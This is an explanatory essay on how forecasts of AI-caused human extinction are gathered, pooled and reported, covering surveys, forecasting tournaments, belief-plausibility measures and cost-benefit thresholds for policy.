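Elkin and Pettigrew propose a test for summaries of a group's probabilities, using the example of scholars who disagree about who wrote Shakespeare's plays. A set of probabilities represents the scholars badly if every scholar would expect some other set to be more accurate. Only weighted averages of the scholars' own probabilities pass this test. But for a single question, any number between the lowest and highest answers is a weighted average under some choice of weights. The 2023 survey's median of 5% and mean of 16.2% therefore both pass,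 and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

To treat the average as evidence, you have to judge how experts' answers depend on the actual risk. Suppose you think the risk is either 0.1% or 10%, and you consider the lower figure four times as likely. Your overall estimate is 2.1%. Then you learn that AI researchers gave a median of 5%. If you think a median that high is twice as likely when the risk is 10% as when it is 0.1%, your estimate should rise to 3.4%. If you think researchers would have given the same median in either case, it should stay at 2.1%.

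Philosophers disagree about how far other people's opinions should move us. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss David Christensen's example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers equally likely. But in an example from Jennifer Lackey, a colleague tells you that two plus two isn't four, and you should start to doubt the colleague. Skeptics of AI risk and people worried about it can each see the other side as being as unreliable as that colleague. Unlike the two friends, they have no past results on similar questions to show whether they are equally good judges.

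### The case against using the numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these probabilities. Their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology starts from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly has to justify its decision, which it can't do with an unexplained estimate of 5%.

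Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar cases. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by about 20%. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

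Another is to calculate the probability from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause human extinction, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their estimates don't address whether people would lose control of it.

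The remaining justification is a forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One reports them exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million questions to be 95% likely to score better on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on squared error.

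Overall scores don't reveal this error well, though, because it affects only one forecast in a hundred. The error is easier to find by looking only at the events that the second forecaster puts at 1%. Of 2,000 such events, about 10 would happen instead of the expected 20, which is usually enough to reveal the error. Large prediction platforms could run this check on their crowds. But few individuals will ever make 2,000 forecasts of 1%, and telling one in a million from one in 100,000 would take far more questions. None of those questions would be about extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for extinction risk.

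They also suggest that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% about an event that then happens, so they advise unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they say that these rules reward reporting the mean of the range. A person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report 0.505%, which is the right probability given that uncertainty, though it may look inflated next to 0.01%.

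Narayanan and Kapoor think averaging doesn't make the estimates reliable, because most forecasters may share the same biases. The 2022 tournament's published medians could make this worse. If a later tournament pays people to predict each other's answers, the easiest method is to start from the old medians and adjust them slightly. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why estimates may be too high and deliberately leave out reasons why they may be too low, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. Leaving these out may be fair in a political debate, but it is not a good way to find the best estimate.

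### Deciding without a number

In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger defends publishing the numbers. Karger says that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts but rarely state them. At a congressional hearing, speakers may assume that the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large they think it is. Once figures are published, critics can say that they are much less worried than the people in the report and explain what they think those people got wrong.

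Karger compares this to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected forecasts of the US economy since the 1960s. The comparison works for tracking how opinions change, but less well for judging accuracy, because economists can soon check their inflation forecasts against the actual figure and people forecasting extinction risk can't.

The two sides agree on more than the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, and they praise the tournament for publishing forecasters' reasoning. Karger accepts that a policymaker can hardly rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online, and that explanations are more useful. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to ignore surveys that report only aggregate results for a group of researchers. That is reasonable if a policymaker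 wants to know the actual risk, but it goes too far if they want to know what researchers think.

A decision about AI risk depends on how likely the risk is, even if nobody names a probability. Suppose a safety law's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only if the risk is above 1%. A legislator who votes against it because nobody knows the risk may not believe that the risk is below 1%, but weighing benefits against drawbacks justifies the vote only if the risk is that low. Even Narayanan and Kapoor have a rough figure in mind. They say that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which puts their limit for an optimistic estimate at around 0.015%.

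They advise choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and rejecting restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay replied that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that good policies should also work if the risk is high.

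### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A probability of 25% can be based on a lot of evidence or almost none. In May 2026, Lohn proposed showing this difference by reporting how strong the evidence is on each side and how much is unknown.

Lohn explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six faces, so your "belief" in a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. The three faces you haven't seen could also have stars, which would make four in all, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6.

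In general, we divide a total of 1 into evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then:

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

In ordinary probability, giving an event a 20% chance means giving an 80% chance that it won't happen. With extinction risk from AI, however, a person can have weak evidence for a catastrophe and no evidence against it.

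Lohn applies this to the two groups in the 2023 project on AI risk, whose initial medians were 0.1% and 25%. They could differ by a factor of 250 and still have the same belief in catastrophe:

| Group | Belief | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

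With these numbers, the groups would agree that there is hardly any direct evidence for a catastrophe, but disagree about the evidence against one and about how much is unknown. A small amount of new evidence would also change the concerned group's 25% a lot. If its evidence against catastrophe rose from 0.0015 to 0.0045, the probability would fall to 10%.

The example shows only what is mathematically possible, because nobody asked the participants these questions. Lohn thinks the groups' beliefs probably did differ, because the concerned group started from evidence for a catastrophe and the skeptics from evidence against one.

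The probabilities in the table also depend on Lohn's formula, which leaves ignorance out. If we split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead, the skeptics' probability becomes 25% and the concerned group's 50%. The ratio between them falls from 250 to 2, although neither group's evidence has changed.

Combining several people's evidence requires more choices. Lohn takes two invented experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe, and asks what to do with the remaining 85% and 80%:

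| Treatment of the remainder | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as ignorance | 0.32 | 1 |
| Count it as evidence against catastrophe, and discard conflicts (Dempster's rule) | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Count it as evidence against catastrophe, and treat conflicts as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 0.03 | 0.32 |

If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, and their separate reasons for expecting one together support a higher belief than either expert's alone. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves a belief of 0.32 in a catastrophe.

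If the rest of each expert's weight is evidence against a catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.03 by the remaining 0.71, which gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.042. Yager's rule leaves that belief at 0.03 and adds the 0.29 to ignorance.

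The same two experts can therefore produce a belief of 3% or 32%. All three results assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret shared evidence differently. In a version of the example that treats each expert as only 30% reliable, logarithmic pooling assigns 0.052 to belief, 0.248 to evidence against and 0.7 to ignorance. The resulting probability is about 17%, between the experts' original figures.

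Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that no rule is always the right one. Evidence is also no easier to quantify than probability. Belief and plausibility could be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have less practice with them, or more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right. But Lohn's main aim is to describe the risk more clearly, whether or not the numbers become more accurate.

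A government also can't decide what to do from a plausibility of 0.9985 alone, because almost anything that we understand badly enough is plausible in this sense. When policymakers ask for a probability, Lohn wants them to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These two questions may be the most useful part of the proposal. Experts can answer both in words, without any rule for combining the answers.

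### Reporting a set of probabilities

A group can also report several probabilities without averaging them. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that if one person says 20% and another says 40%, their collective opinion could be the whole interval from 20% to 40%. It could also be just those two numbers, which leaves out compromises that nobody holds. Either way, nobody has to decide how to weight each person's estimate. Like the geometric mean of odds, this method is consistent with Bayes' rule.

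The main weakness is that one extreme answer can make the interval almost useless. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert who knows how the group will combine its opinions and submits an extreme, unsupported number, so that the interval runs from 1% to 99%. The method cannot give that expert less weight, and anyone who leaves the answer out must justify ignoring it.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave estimates from nearly zero to nearly certain, so the full range is almost uninformative. The middle half of their estimates is more informative, running from 0.25% to 12%, Narayanan and Kapoor note. The superforecasters' 75th percentile was only 1%. These ranges measure how much people disagree, so the experts' range doesn't mean that the true risk has a 50% chance of lying between 0.25% and 12%.

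Roussos reaches a similar view in a thesis that considers the problem from the policymaker's side. Roussos cautiously recommends the arithmetic mean for anyone who has to combine experts' opinions, but argues that every method contains a hidden value judgment about which errors matter most. Roussos then develops a way of making decisions with several nested sets of probabilities instead of a single number.

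### A share of votes reported as a probability

Even one number can mislead readers if the experts were asked a different question from the one readers have in mind. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts had predicted what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute reported the result for that scenario as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

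An expected share of votes is different from a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win. Suppose a panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. If the panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, the expected share is 36%. Under the same assumptions, an expected share of 23% would imply only about a 4% chance of rapid progress.

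Readers pointed out the mistake, and by early December the institute had corrected it. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the new description doesn't show how respondents understood the question. At least one later said he had misread it, and others probably did too.

The institute had a good reason for the unusual question. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Still, the institute could have asked for both the probability and the expected share of votes. The mistake also affects any overall estimate of risk built from the scenarios. With the panel's median risks of catastrophe by 2100, moving 19 percentage points from the rapid scenario to the slow one lowers that estimate by about 1.5 points.

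Writers can also easily leave out the qualification that a scenario is only the closest match. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that economists gave a 47% probability that the moderate scenario "would most closely match the world in 2030." But it describes their 14% for the rapid scenario as the chance of it "materializing," which is a stronger claim.

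### What a careful report includes

Most of these misunderstandings are avoidable if the figure comes with a few facts about where it came from. For the general question in the 2023 Expert Survey, they would be:

| Item | 2023 Expert Survey |
|---|---|
| Outcome in the question | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," caused by "future AI advances" |
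| Deadline and conditions | None |
| Who answered | 1,321 authors from five AI conferences and one journal |
| Response rate | 15% for the whole survey |
| Median and mean | 5% and 16.2% |
| Spread | The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and 47% of respondents said 10% or more |
| Answers of 0% | Probably at least one in twenty, since the 5th percentile was 0% |

Every reader needs to know any conditions attached to the estimates. The number of estimates of zero matters mainly to readers who want to calculate a geometric mean. If respondents explained their answers, the report should include their main reasons so that readers can judge them.

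A news article could summarize the table in one sentence: "In a 2023 survey that 15% of invited AI researchers answered, half put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or less, but nearly half put it at 10% or more." That is much longer than "experts say 5%," but readers learn who answered, what they were asked about and how much they disagreed.

### When the exact figure matters

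A policymaker doesn't always need to settle who is right. Suppose a measure costs K, would prevent a fraction r of the risk, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of L. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the measure is worthwhile if the probability p is high enough:

p × r × L > K, or p > K / (r × L)

To use invented figures, suppose we value the loss of everyone alive at $10,000 trillion, or about $1.2 million per person, and each measure would prevent 1% of the risk. The choice then depends on both the cost and the estimate:

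| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if the risk is above | At 0.38% | At 5% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.01% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| $10 trillion | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| $50 trillion | 50% | No | No | No |

Superforecasters, AI researchers and the people at the 2026 meeting could all support the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive one without agreeing about the risk. Their disagreement matters for the two measures in between. A tournament participant who put the risk at one in a billion would pay no more than $100,000 for any of the four, and so would reject them all.

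The other figures in the formula can matter as much as the probability. If a measure would prevent only 0.1% of the risk, every threshold in the table becomes ten times higher. If the loss L includes all the people who might live in the future, it could be thousands of times larger. Even a tiny probability would then justify enormous spending, so disagreement about p would hardly matter. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a very small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

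An estimate may also take into account the measures that people are considering to reduce the risk. Another reader commenting on the essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If we were certain to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be a terrible reason to cancel the mission. Similarly, forecasters may give a low probability of extinction from AI because they expect companies and governments to work hard on safety. To judge whether that work is worthwhile, they would have to estimate the risk with and without it.

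When forecasters expect harm can matter more than the total risk they estimate. The skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project were far apart on the risk by 2100, but much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. In the interview with Karger, Rodriguez suggested that this gives both groups reason to support many of the same precautions, with less urgency for the skeptics. Both could support long-term research on controlling AI. They would be more likely to disagree about an expensive restriction that has to start this year, because a skeptic who expects the danger to come centuries from now has time to wait for better evidence.
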